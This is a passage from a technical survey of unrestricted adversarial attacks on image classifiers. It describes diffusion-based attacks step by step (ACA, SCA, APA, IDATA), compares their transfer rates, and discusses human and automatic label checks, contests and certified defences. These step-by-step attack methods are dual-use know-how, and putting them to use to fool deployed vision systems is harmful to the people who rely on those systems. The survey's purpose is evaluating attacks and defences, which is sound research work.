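For example, suppose √ā is 0.8 at step t − 1 and 0.6 at step t, and one value of zₜ₋₁ is 1. If the network predicts noise of 0.5 there, inversion gives zₜ = 0.925. If it then predicts noise of 0.55 from 0.925, denoising returns 0.977 instead of the original 1.

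Captions make this worse, because classifier-free guidance multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the caption, by default by 7.5 in Stable Diffusion. If the prediction is 0.53 without the caption and 0.55 with it, the program uses 0.68, and the rebuilt value is 0.916. The error is more than three times as large, and there may be 50 such steps.

### Content-based attack, step by step

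Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, start from the idea that realistic pictures fill only a thin region, or manifold, of all possible pixel combinations, and that a good generator has learned where it lies. An attack that moves only within this region should be able to change shape, texture and colour together and still produce a realistic picture. Their method, Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), works as follows:

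1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph.
2. DDIM inversion finds the starting noise in 50 steps, without exaggerating the caption, and records every stage along the way.
3. The program denoises with the usual factor of 7.5. At each step it adjusts the numbers that represent the empty caption, ten times, until the result lands close to the recorded stage. This corrects most of the reconstruction error.
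4. The attack adds a change δ to the starting noise. No value may move by more than 0.1, about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.
5. It generates the picture and raises the cross-entropy loss of a surrogate, a classifier to which the attacker has full access, minus 0.1 times the squared distance from the original. It repeats this for ten steps of 0.04.

The fifth step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the starting noise. Computing it exactly would require backpropagating through all 50 passes of the diffusion network, which takes too much memory. Chen and colleagues replace the derivative through those passes with a constant of about 14.6. The update rule divides the gradient by its size and then keeps only the signs, so the constant cancels out. In effect, ACA applies the classifier's gradient at the finished picture directly to the starting noise, as if the noise were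 a scaled copy of the picture.

Across ten ImageNet classifiers, the average error rate was 6.8% on the original photographs and 7.4% on photographs that the program had rebuilt without any attack. Reconstruction alone therefore adds few errors, and the much higher error rates under ACA come from the altered code.

DiffAttack, which Jianqi Chen and colleagues presented in the same year, also inverts the photograph and alters the code, but it adds two terms based on the diffusion network's attention maps. Cross-attention maps link each area of the picture to the words of the caption, and self-attention maps link the areas to one another. The first term flattens the cross-attention maps, so that no area stands out as belonging to the word for the object. They reason that a change that hides the object from a model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures should also hide it from classifiers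 the attacker has never seen. The second term keeps the self-attention maps close to those of the unattacked picture, which preserves the layout and the outlines.

### Keeping hold of the original

ACA sometimes alters the subject of the photograph. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because BLIP-2's captions describe some pictures too poorly. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) show examples in *SCA*. In one, the photograph shows a woman sitting in a sled with a man beside her, but the woman is missing from the attack image.

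SCA uses an inversion that is exact by construction. For each step t, the program mixes the photograph with independent random noise to get xₜ. It then asks what extra noise zₜ the denoising step would have needed to land exactly on xₜ₋₁:

zₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − μ̂ₜ) / σₜ,

where μ̂ₜ is the network's prediction and σₜ the amount of noise that the step adds. If the prediction is 0.4, the target is 0.7 and σₜ is 0.2, the program stores 1.5. However wrong the network is, adding the stored noise corrects it. The stored values hold much of the photograph, and SCA leaves them fixed while it alters the starting noise. They therefore pull the new picture back towards the original.

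A faster sampling method reduces denoising to 10 to 20 steps. ACA's constant gradient no longer works well with so few steps, so SCA estimates the gradient by slightly changing the starting noise in random directions and measuring how the image changes. On four classifiers other than the surrogate, the success rate was 23% with the constant gradient and 57% with the estimated one.

SCA also uses longer captions from LLaVA-NeXT, a model that can describe images in detail. In a test with a photograph of a coffee cup, the picture ended up far from the original with a short caption but stayed close to it with a long one. With no caption, the picture hardly changed and the attack failed.

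Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, object to combining similarity and misclassification in one loss, as ACA does, because the easiest way to fool a classifier is to damage the picture. Their method, APA, separates the two goals. It first trains a small set of extra weights on a single photograph until the diffusion model can reproduce it even from slightly altered noise. It then alters the starting noise to fool the classifier.

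The second stage combines a search over the code with a push from the classifier during denoising, similar to AdvDiff's. In the survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed, these are separate classes of attack. APA also averages the gradient over half-finished versions of the picture, so that the result does not depend too much on the surrogate. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ACA's constant gradient, the plain search over the code reached a transfer rate of 48%. Adding the push alone raised this to 55%, the averaging alone to 62%, and both together to 75%. Computing the full gradient, by recalculating the intermediate stages when needed, raised the rate to 88%, though this version also used 10 denoising steps instead of 50.

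APA allows each value of the starting noise to move by 0.4, four times ACA's limit. Ten steps of 0.04 add up to at most 0.4, so the limit never restricts the search. The memorised photograph keeps the picture recognisable instead.

Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, a different team from SCA's, solve the memory problem in another way. They run two copies of the code, x and y, through the denoising process and update them in turn:

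uˣ = a · zˣ + b · ε(zʸ), then uʸ = a · zʸ + b · ε(uˣ).

A program that has uˣ and uʸ can compute ε(uˣ), subtract it to recover zʸ, and then recover zˣ in the same way. It can rebuild every earlier stage exactly while it computes the gradient, so it doesn't need to store them. Peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and no longer grows with the number of steps.

IDATA inverts only 20 of the 50 steps, so that the noise retains some of the photograph, and uses the name of the true class as the caption. It splits the code into a coarse part and fine detail and changes only the coarse part. In Pan and colleagues' ablation, this restriction made the pictures look more like the originals but lowered the transfer rate from 67.1% to 64.4%, although they present it as a way to improve transfer.

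### Transfer rates

ACA, SCA and APA were tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten classifiers, six convolutional networks and four vision transformers. The table gives the average percentage of images that fooled the nine classifiers other than the surrogate. The last column shows how much the attack raised the average score from NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture. It shows the increase rather than the score itself because the originals' average score differs between two of the papers (5.15 and 4.99).

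| Attack | Surrogate: MobileViT | MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | NIMA gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 56.9 | 54.4 | 59.5 | 58.7 | +0.39 |
| SCA | 57.5 | 54.5 | 59.3 | 58.7 | +0.17 |
| APA, constant gradient | 65.9 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 66.2 | +0.30 |
| APA, full gradient | 77.5 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 74.8 | +0.40 |

SCA transfers no better than ACA. Pan and colleagues report SCA averages three to four points higher than those here, but they include the surrogate model, on which every attack does best, and leave it out of the ACA averages beside them.

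SCA's advantage is speed. On an Nvidia A100 graphics card, ACA takes 125 seconds per image, about half of it for the inversion, while SCA takes 9.9 seconds. Natural Color Fool, the recolouring attack, takes 10.5. Chen and colleagues expected that faster sampling could cut ACA's time to about six seconds. APA's full-gradient version saves memory but requires extra computation, so Jiang and colleagues cut its denoising to 10 steps.

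With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Natural Color Fool averaged 41.9%. ACA is hardly better than Natural Color Fool on networks similar to the surrogate, such as ResNet-152 (61.7% against 60.5%). Its advantage is on vision transformers, especially Swin-B (51.9% against 19.8%). Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested. The search stays among natural images whatever the surrogate's design, and Stable Diffusion uses self-attention, as transformers do.

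IDATA's test used eleven classifiers, including two built from plain fully connected layers (Mixer-B and Mixer-L), so its rates do not belong in the same table. But it reran ACA and DiffAttack under its own conditions, along with an ordinary pixel attack. The last column gives LPIPS for attacks on ResNet-50. LPIPS measures how far apart two images are in the features of a trained network, and identical images score 0.

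| Attack | Surrogate: ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Swin-B | Mixer-B | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack (DI-FGSM) | 40.5 | 26.4 | 45.8 | 30.9 | 0.143 |
| ACA | 60.5 | 36.7 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 0.378 |
| DiffAttack | 60.9 | 34.6 | 61.2 | 53.1 | 0.137 |
| IDATA | 62.7 | 37.6 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 0.133 |

All four columns of rates exclude the surrogate, although the published averages for Inception-v3 include it. IDATA leads ACA by only one or two points, a small difference on 1,000 images. The difference in LPIPS is larger, with IDATA and DiffAttack staying much closer to the originals than ACA does. Pan and colleagues measured memory use but give no running times for any of these attacks.

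### Texture, content or hidden noise

ACA's images often differ from the originals in ways that are easy to describe. In one example, the colour of the sky and the texture of a hot air balloon change, and in another, a strawberry changes both shape and colour. In a comparison from the SCA paper, ACA altered a coffee cup and its surroundings, while SCA changed only the pattern in the foam and some lettering. These attacks alter the content of an image, and the attacker does not choose what changes, unlike in attacks that only recolour a photograph or only transfer a texture.

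DiffAttack and IDATA are harder to categorise. Their LPIPS scores match those of the pixel attack, so their changes may amount to faint noise passed through a generator. But at the same LPIPS they transfer far better than the pixel attack, by 20 points or more with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, which ordinary noise would not explain.

DiffPure, the defence that removes pixel noise with a diffusion model, gives a more direct test. When Pan and colleagues used it to clean images made against Mixer-B, the pixel attack's success rate fell by 52 points, DiffAttack's by 14 and IDATA's by 7. Most of what fools the classifier in IDATA's images therefore survives DiffPure. It may be a slight change of shading or texture, spread over areas too large for DiffPure to treat as noise. That would fit with IDATA changing only the coarse part of the code. When Pan and colleagues changed only the fine detail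 instead, the pictures showed noise-like artefacts.

### How much may change

Limiting how far an attack can move the code does not limit how much the picture can change. The ACA paper assumes that a δ of at most 0.1 will keep the picture consistent with the original, but the SCA paper finds that even small changes to the code can alter the picture greatly. APA moves the code up to four times as far as ACA, yet its pictures are more like the originals (LPIPS 0.23 to 0.25, compared with 0.37 for ACA in the same test). The effect of a given change to the code depends on how strongly the rest of the procedure preserves the original photograph.

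SCA's definition of an attack includes a limit on the "semantic distance" between the original and adversarial images, but its algorithm never computes that distance. IDATA comes closest to applying such a limit. Its loss includes LPIPS, and Pan and colleagues chose the depth of inversion by allowing an LPIPS of at most 0.14. This returns to capping the distance from an original, but measures it with a network's features instead of pixel values.

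Under Brown and colleagues' rule, these changes don't matter as long as people agree on the label. The image of the sled without its passenger still shows a sled, so if the label is "sled", it remains a valid attack even though the scene has changed. A much smaller change could turn one breed of dog into another and make the label wrong. Under Fazlija and colleagues' definition, the sled image would probably fail, because people who compared it with the original would notice that the passenger was missing.

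### What the quality scores can settle

The papers use two kinds of automatic score. NIMA and similar scores rate a picture without comparing it to the original. ACA's images scored better than the unaltered photographs on all five of the scores that Chen and colleagues used. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that the networks behind these scores were trained on collections that include retouched photographs, and Stable Diffusion's small edits resemble retouching. As with the scores that Dai and colleagues used, an attractive picture would score just as well if it showed the wrong object or looked nothing like the original.

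LPIPS and similar scores compare the attack image with the original photograph. They support the claim that SCA, APA and IDATA stay closer to the photograph than ACA does, since all three papers agree on this. The size of the difference is less certain, because ACA's LPIPS is 0.60 in SCA's test and 0.37 or 0.38 in the other two. The CLIP score, which compares the two images using CLIP's image network, could fall even if people saw no difference, because the attack images may fool CLIP too.

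None of these scores distinguishes a classifier's mistake from an image that no longer shows the labelled object. Such an image should count as a successful attack on nearly every classifier, whatever its design, so these images would raise transfer rates evenly. This matters for ACA in particular because its rates are unusually even. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they range from 52% to 69% across the nine other classifiers, while Natural Color Fool's range from 20% to 71%.

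The lowest of these rates is a rough upper limit on the share of images that lost their object, assuming every classifier rejects the old label when the object has gone. That limit is about half, or about a quarter in IDATA's re-run with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The true share may be far lower, since Chen and colleagues describe such changes as occasional, and their own explanations for the even transfer could also be right. APA's plain search, with the photograph memorised, transferred less well than ACA (48% against 59%), as one would expect if some of ACA's success came from changes to the subject. But APA's full version reached 88% with pictures closer to the originals, so a high transfer rate does not require large changes.

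## Who decides the true label of an attack image

An attack succeeds only if the classifier's output differs from the true label, which an attack program cannot look up. Most experiments reuse the label of the original photograph or three-dimensional model, or use the class that the attacker requested from a generator. In a few, researchers ask people whether a change is visible, whether the picture looks real, or what it shows.

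### Four properties and four hard cases

Papers often merge four properties of an attack image:

- The change is invisible, so people who see the original and the attack image side by side cannot tell them apart.
- The image looks real, so people who see it alone take it for an ordinary picture.
- People agree on its class.
- The class they agree on is the intended one, meaning the label that the attack's score relies on.

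If the original photograph is real and clearly shows its class, an invisibly changed copy will still look real, and people will agree on its class and choose the one the attacker intended. An image with all three properties may still have been visibly changed, and an image can have some of them without the others. For example, it can look real while people disagree about its class, or while they all agree on a class the attacker did not intend.

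Fazlija and colleagues use "imperceptibility" to mean something closer to looking real than to an invisible change. Their participants rate each image on its own, so an image like the sled photograph that lost its passenger could pass, although anyone comparing it with the original would notice the change. The standard is also the collection the originals came from, not an ideal photograph. ImageNet contains many old, low-resolution pictures, so an attack image with the same flaws would count as unmodified.

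Four hard cases show how the properties come apart:

| Image | Invisible change? | Looks real? | Do people agree on the class? | Is it the intended class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit 1 from a generator | No original to compare | Possibly | Often not | Not if most people read a 7 |
| Cat with elephant skin | No | No | Mostly, on "cat" | Yes, if shape decides |
| Photograph of a bus from below | Nobody altered the picture | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes for the object, perhaps not for the viewer |
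| Realistic generated bird of no clear species | No original to compare | Yes | On "bird" but not on the species | Nothing outside the picture can settle it |

Real handwriting has smudges too, so a smudged digit may look genuine. Tramèr and colleagues give their oracle an extra "garbage" class for images that people cannot label. If the smudged image belongs in that class, none of the ten digits is correct, so a classifier that must choose one has not made a mistake that a person would avoid.

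People shown a cat with an elephant's skin texture notice the odd skin at once and still call it a cat. They are following a convention, shared by most viewers, that shape matters more than surface, and someone who answers "elephant" is applying a different rule to the same picture.

If five people see only the underside of the bus and all say "truck", it is still a bus, and they could find out by walking around it. Whether a classifier that also labels it a truck is wrong depends on the purpose of the test. The object's identity matters if the classifier is for a car that has to avoid it, but the viewers' answer matters if a researcher wants to know whether the classifier recognises objects as well as people do.

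The generated image isn't a photo of a real bird, so if the attacker asked for a goldfinch and people can't tell whether it shows one, no further investigation will help. Whether people can agree on a label then depends on the list of classes. Non-experts would agree that the image shows a bird, but they could not choose reliably among ImageNet's many species.

### What a success rate counts

Papers on the three families of attack report similar-looking success rates that measure different things. Engstrom and colleagues assumed that rotation did not change the label, Bhattad and colleagues tested separately whether the images looked real, and Song and colleagues counted how many of the images that fooled a certified classifier showed the requested digit.

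Suppose an attacker has 1,000 images that all fool a classifier. Without a label check, the reported success rate would be 100%. If people check the images and accept 888 as the intended class, the rate is 88.8%, which is Song and colleagues' figure for Kolter and Wong's classifier. If people accept only 300, the checked rate falls to 30%, but the unchecked rate is still 100%.

These rates also leave out failed attempts. If finding the 1,000 images took 4,000 tries, then 22%, 15% or 7.5% of the tries produced a valid attack.

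The rejected images also affect the classifier's accuracy. Suppose people accept 300 of the 1,000, assign 500 to the class the classifier predicted, and cannot label the other 200. The classifier was then right on 500 of the 800 labelled images, so its accuracy on them is 62.5%, not zero.

Skipping the label check can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Say an attacker makes 1,000 attempts against each, fooling classifier A every time and classifier B 500 times. If people accept the intended labels of 300 of the images that fooled A and 450 of those that fooled B, then B made more real mistakes, although the attack's unchecked success rate against B is half as high.

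The result of a label check depends on how much agreement it requires. If each of five people independently labels an image "1" with probability 0.7, at least three of them choose "1" with probability 0.84, so the image usually passes a majority vote. All five choose it with probability 0.17, so the image usually fails if the vote must be unanimous. For a clear image, which each person labels "1" with probability 0.95, these probabilities are 0.999 and 0.77. Requiring a unanimous vote therefore removes most doubtful images but also some clear ones.

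### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues chose the strict rule for their contest. They picked the classes "bird" and "bicycle" because people can tell them apart in almost any picture and ordinary classifiers can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered photographs of them. They also wanted a task too hard for a simple hand-written program.

In the contest described in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), at least three people judge every image an attacker submits. They say whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. A judge who answers "definitely yes" also states that they are confident no other judge will say no. The judges then mark the largest bird or bicycle in the picture. The image is valid only if all of them are certain that one class is present and the other absent. The organisers would discard an ambiguous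 image, such as a bird riding a bicycle. The object must also fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. It must not be a toy, painting or sculpture, but a photorealistic rendering is allowed.

These rules settle the label by excluding most of the hard cases. An image of a smudged or half-hidden object fails, and one of a bird with elephant skin might fail because a judge could take the bird for a sculpture. A realistic generated image of a bird would pass, since the bird's species does not matter.

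A model that declined every image would never be wrong, so each model must first label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs correctly. It can then decline any attack image without penalty. The rules allow a defender to exploit this by answering only on pictures that closely resemble ordinary photographs.

The goal was a classifier that makes no confident errors, so the contest does not use a success rate. A single valid image that the model confidently mislabels breaks the defence, however rare such images are. The first defence to survive 90 days was to win half of the prize pool.

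Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up before the contest, with fixed sets of pixel attacks and of rotated and shifted pictures. They warned that adding random noise to each picture and returning only 0 or 1 instead of a probability would stop both pixel attacks without making the classifier any better. A December 2019 entry on the project's scoreboard, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, reached 100% against every attack when the model could decline a fifth of the images.

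The full contest seems never to have opened. In April 2020 the organisers were checking that entry and "preparing to launch" the main event, according to a status note in a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code repository of Brown and colleagues last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a listing updated in December 2025.

### A competition with people as the final judges

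Another competition did run, with weaker rules. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe how about a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers that they could not inspect. In the early stages a program scored the entries by multiplying three numbers:

score = 100 × S_ASR × S_FID × S_LPIPS.

S_ASR is the share of images that fooled the classifier. S_FID is higher when the attack images as a set resemble the originals, and S_LPIPS is higher when each image stays close to its own original. The organisers added S_LPIPS because teams could otherwise have submitted unrelated internet photographs that classifiers already get wrong.

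People decided the final ranking, on 5,000 new photographs. Five annotators compared each successful attack image with its original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. If the majority thought so, the image scored zero. Otherwise it scored its average quality rating divided by five. (The printed scale gives 1 for the best quality, but the formula makes sense only if 5 is the best.)

The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000. Among the five best teams, the one with the fourth-highest machine score in the previous stage came second with the human judges, which the organisers attribute to the good visual quality of its images. The two stages are only loosely comparable because the final used new photographs, but the result suggests that the automatic score poorly predicted what people would accept.

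The competition set no pixel limit, but the winning method was an ordinary pixel attack. For each photograph, the team tried limits from 4 to 64 steps out of 255 and stopped at the smallest one that made a second group of classifiers give the true class a probability below 1%. Changing the pixels as little as possible was the safest way to keep the label.

### Attacks that change the label and keep the answer

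An inherited label can also hide a classifier's mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues study a small change that gives an image a new true label while the classifier's answer stays the same. With o for people's label, f for the classifier's and x for a correctly classified image, the attacker looks for an x* with

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x*) = f(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x),

where o(x*) must be a real class, not the garbage one.

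One attack program starts with a handwritten digit, such as an 8. It slightly rotates and shifts the training images of all other digits and picks the one closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. To limit the number of changed pixels, one version groups the differences between the two images into clusters and copies only some of them onto the 8, until it becomes a 3. The successful images differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. The method relies on the assumption that small rotations and shifts don't change the label.

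Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program's attacks succeeded on 55 of 100 images when it changed a few pixels, on 21 when every pixel could change by up to 0.3, and on 37 when the limit was 0.4. Attacks that a member of the team made by hand within the 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time.

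Defended networks did worse than an undefended one on these images. With a limit of 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label that people saw for 33% of the successful images. A network adversarially trained with the same limit did so for none of them, because it had learned to ignore changes of that size. The test sets were small, but the pattern was the same for every defence tested.

Tramèr and colleagues also took the certified network they had tested on hand-altered digits and ran it on the program's 100 images within the 0.4 limit. Its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but people's labels only about 60% of the time. An experimenter who kept the original labels would have reported the network's accuracy as 96%.

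No choice of limit avoids the problem, because pixel distance does not match how much an image's meaning changes. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that nobody would notice. A classifier that keeps its answer throughout that distance will call the pineapple a goldfinch, but one that doesn't may be fooled by noise of the same size.

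If an attacker changes an 8 into a 3 and the classifier still calls it an 8, the image is a misclassified 3. Without a limit on distance, such images belong to Song and colleagues' set A_u, whatever picture the attacker started from, and don't need a separate category. A scoring program that keeps the original label "8" would wrongly record the classifier's answer as correct.

### Automatic stand-ins for people

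Asking people takes time and money, so most recent papers use automatic scores, each measuring at most one of the four properties. LPIPS is a substitute for asking people whether a change is visible. FID is some evidence of whether the images look real, but it compares whole sets of images without using labels. If a generator drew a bird for every requested bicycle and a bicycle for every requested bird, in equal numbers, it would get the same FID as a generator that made no mistakes.

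In its usual form, the CLIP score measures how well an image matches a caption, so it comes closest to checking whether the image shows the intended class. But an attack image may fool CLIP too.

Fazlija and colleagues tested such scores against human judgement. They ran six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and collected ratings from 346 people, at least 50 for each attack. After passing tests for colour-blindness and for understanding the task, each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 attack images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed only if a statistical test gave positive evidence that the average ratings of the real and attack images were within 0.2 of each other, so failing to find a difference was not enough.

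The table gives the average ratings. "Combined score" is the sum of the points an attack gets for its rank on each of eight automatic measures, with a maximum of 40. AdvPP, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), draws images from a distribution that favours those the classifier gets wrong and those close in meaning to the original.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier (%) | People, attack images | People, real images | GPT-4o, attack images | Combined score |
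|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 | 21 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 | 31 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 | 21 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 17 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 11 |

None of the attacks passed. Even for AdvPP, the gap between real and attack images was 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance. The combined score ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found its images the most obviously modified. Among the single measures that Fazlija and colleagues compared, TOPIQ correlated best with people's ratings, but the correlation rarely exceeded 0.3.

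The result for cAdv contrasts with Bhattad and colleagues' realism test, in which workers chose the recoloured picture almost half of the time. This could be because Fazlija and colleagues attacked a more robust network, which may require stronger colours, and explained common kinds of image editing to their participants beforehand. A realism score therefore depends on the attack, its target, the question people answered and the other images in the test. People rated the same real photographs at about 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the experiments, but at only 0.59 when AdvPP's images were mixed in, presumably because they became more suspicious.

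GPT-4o rated the same images for under $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for the human study. It rated 96% of the real photographs positively. It rated between 89% and 95% of the images from four of the attacks negatively, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. People also found AdvPP's images the hardest to spot. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a rough first screen, though newer models may do better.

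In all these ratings, the participants and GPT-4o judged only whether a picture looked modified, not what it showed. This gap matters most for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its images as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble their originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. This suggests that some of ACA's successful images may no longer show the labelled object, but it does not establish how many. The survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed compares diffusion attacks on five criteria, including success rate and transfer, but none is a label check by people.

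### When one model certifies another's mistakes

A model that can describe pictures could also check the labels. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the problems with model judges in language-model research, where they decide whether an answer is harmful. The judges are not as good as human judgement, and an attack can fool both the judge and the target model. A defence that uses the same judge internally is guaranteed a perfect score.

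Suppose 1,000 images fool a classifier and 600 of them really show the intended class. A judge model that is right 95% of the time, regardless of the image, accepts 570 of these valid images and 20 of the other 400. Its total of 590 is close to the true 600. But images that fool one model often fool others. If half of the valid images also fool the judge, it accepts only 300 of them plus the 20 invalid ones, and the classifier appears far more robust than it is.

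The error goes the other way if the classifier that judges the images also guided the attacker's search. Song and colleagues' attack adjusts each image until an auxiliary classifier is confident that it shows the requested digit. If the same classifier then judged the results, it would accept nearly every image, including those that people read as something else. In the example, the count could rise from 600 to almost 1,000.

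An automatic judge is safer if people also check a random sample of its verdicts, and the sample can be small. At the cost per rating in Fazlija and colleagues' study, five labels for each of 200 images would cost a little over £40, although naming an object may take longer than rating a picture. If 60% of the images were valid, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within about 7 percentage points of that share.

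## Whether robustness to one kind of attack protects against another

A defender who has hardened a classifier against pixel noise needs to know whether it will also withstand rotated, recoloured and generated images. Papers on unrestricted attacks often argue that it won't:

1. Pixel-noise defences, whether they use training or proof, deal only with images within a small distance ε of a labelled original.
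2. An attacker may use images that lie further away.
3. People can easily label some of these distant images, and the defended classifier gets them wrong.
4. The defence therefore fails against such an attacker.

A certified defence has limited coverage by definition. Whether adversarial training is similarly limited is an open question, because a network that learns to resist one kind of change might also resist others. Whether an attacker may go beyond the covered changes depends on the setting. The third premise is true of any classifier that makes mistakes, since Song and colleagues' set A_u includes ordinary photographs that the classifier misclassifies. The argument therefore depends on how easily an attacker can find such images, and on whether an undefended classifier would do any better.

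Song and colleagues answered only the first of these questions. People recognised the requested digit in nearly nine out of ten images that fooled the two certified networks, but Song and colleagues did not run the same attack on an undefended network. In their transfer test, the certified networks made two to five times as many mistakes on the noise-free images as two ordinary networks did. However, they had made those images against an adversarially trained network, which may resemble the certified networks more closely than the ordinary ones.

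### What a certificate is worth

The word "fails" in the conclusion can mean that a defence does not meet its proven guarantee, or that it does not keep a user safe. Song and colleagues concede that their attack does not show the first kind of failure, because their threat model differs from the one the certificates cover.

A certificate is still useful. Before deployment, it bounds how many errors faint changes can cause on images like those in the test set. During use, the program can attempt the same kind of proof on each new image. If the proof succeeds, every image within the certified distance of the new one gets the same label. So if the new image is a genuine scan that someone has altered within that distance, it gets the label the original would have received.

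Neither guarantee ensures that the network labels a new image correctly. If an attacker generates an image of a 3 that the network classifies as a 5 by a wide margin, the proof can succeed and certify the wrong label.

A bank might read cheque amounts with a network certified against small pixel changes. The certificate gives no protection against a forger who writes the cheque, because the forger controls every stroke. It does protect against an intruder who can alter the stored scans but must keep the changes faint, although Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers face this constraint. Certificates also cover accidental disturbances such as sensor noise, but users don't need a worst-case proof against noise that nobody designed.

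### Pixel training against rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues ran their rotation and shift attacks on networks that had trained against ℓ∞ pixel noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Pictures shown | MNIST, ordinary training | MNIST, pixel-noise training | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, pixel-noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 80.2 |
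| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 88.0 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| Worst shift on the grid | 89.8 | 34.1 | 66.2 | 59.0 |
| Worst rotation on the grid | 71.0 | 72.0 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Worst combination on the grid | 26.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

On MNIST, training on pixel noise made the network much worse at handling shifts and did not change how well it handled rotations. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on pixel noise did slightly better against shifts and rotations combined, but its accuracy was still only 6%. Against shifts or rotations alone, both CIFAR-10 networks kept about the same fraction of the accuracy they had on unaltered images.

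The harm from pixel-noise training on MNIST may be specific to the network Engstrom and colleagues used. Their ordinary MNIST network averages its features over all positions before it chooses a digit, which should make it tolerate shifts unusually well. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, repeated the test with a different network design on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. Against the worst rotation and shift on MNIST, the ordinary network scored 0.0% and the pixel-trained one 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network scored 5.9% and the pixel-trained one about 9%. In both studies, pixel-noise training gave almost no protection against these movements.

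Engstrom and colleagues also added pixel noise to moved pictures and found that the losses in accuracy roughly add up. For example, if noise alone lowers accuracy by 20 points and movement alone lowers it by 30, the two together lower it by about 50. If the same weakness caused both kinds of error, the combined loss would be smaller, because the two attacks would mostly fool the network on the same pictures.

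### Scoring a defence on attacks it has not seen

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a wider test. They adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks. They then scored defences on six attacks that a defender is not supposed to train against:

- ℓ1 noise, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes.
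- A smooth warp adapted from Xiao and colleagues' attack.
- A JPEG attack, which alters the frequency values that a JPEG file stores instead of pixels.
- Artificial fog and artificial snow, in which the attacker optimises the weather pattern.
- Gabor noise, a striped pattern laid over the picture.

To compare attacks of different strength, Kang and colleagues measure how well a network could do if it had trained for the attack in question. ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that adversarial training against attack A achieves when the attack has strength ε. A network's score against A adds up its accuracies at six strengths and divides by the matching ATA values:

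UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ).

Suppose a network's accuracies against fog are 70, 50, 30, 15, 5 and 0, a total of 170. If networks trained on fog reach 85, 80, 70, 60, 45 and 30, a total of 370, the score is 46. The network correctly classifies slightly less than half as many attacked pictures as the networks trained on fog. mUAR is the mean of the scores for the six attacks.

The six strengths are needed because results at a single strength can mislead. In one test, a network trained on ℓ2 noise seemed to resist weak warps well, but its accuracy fell sharply against strong ones. Kang and colleagues stopped increasing the strength once a specially trained network fell below 25% accuracy or the pictures began to confuse people. The second condition is an informal check that the pictures still match their labels.

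The table shows some of their results. The ℓ∞ limits are in steps out of 255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Score against ℓ∞ noise | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ noise, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 noise, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
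| ℓ∞ limit 8 and ℓ2 limit 2,400 together | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |

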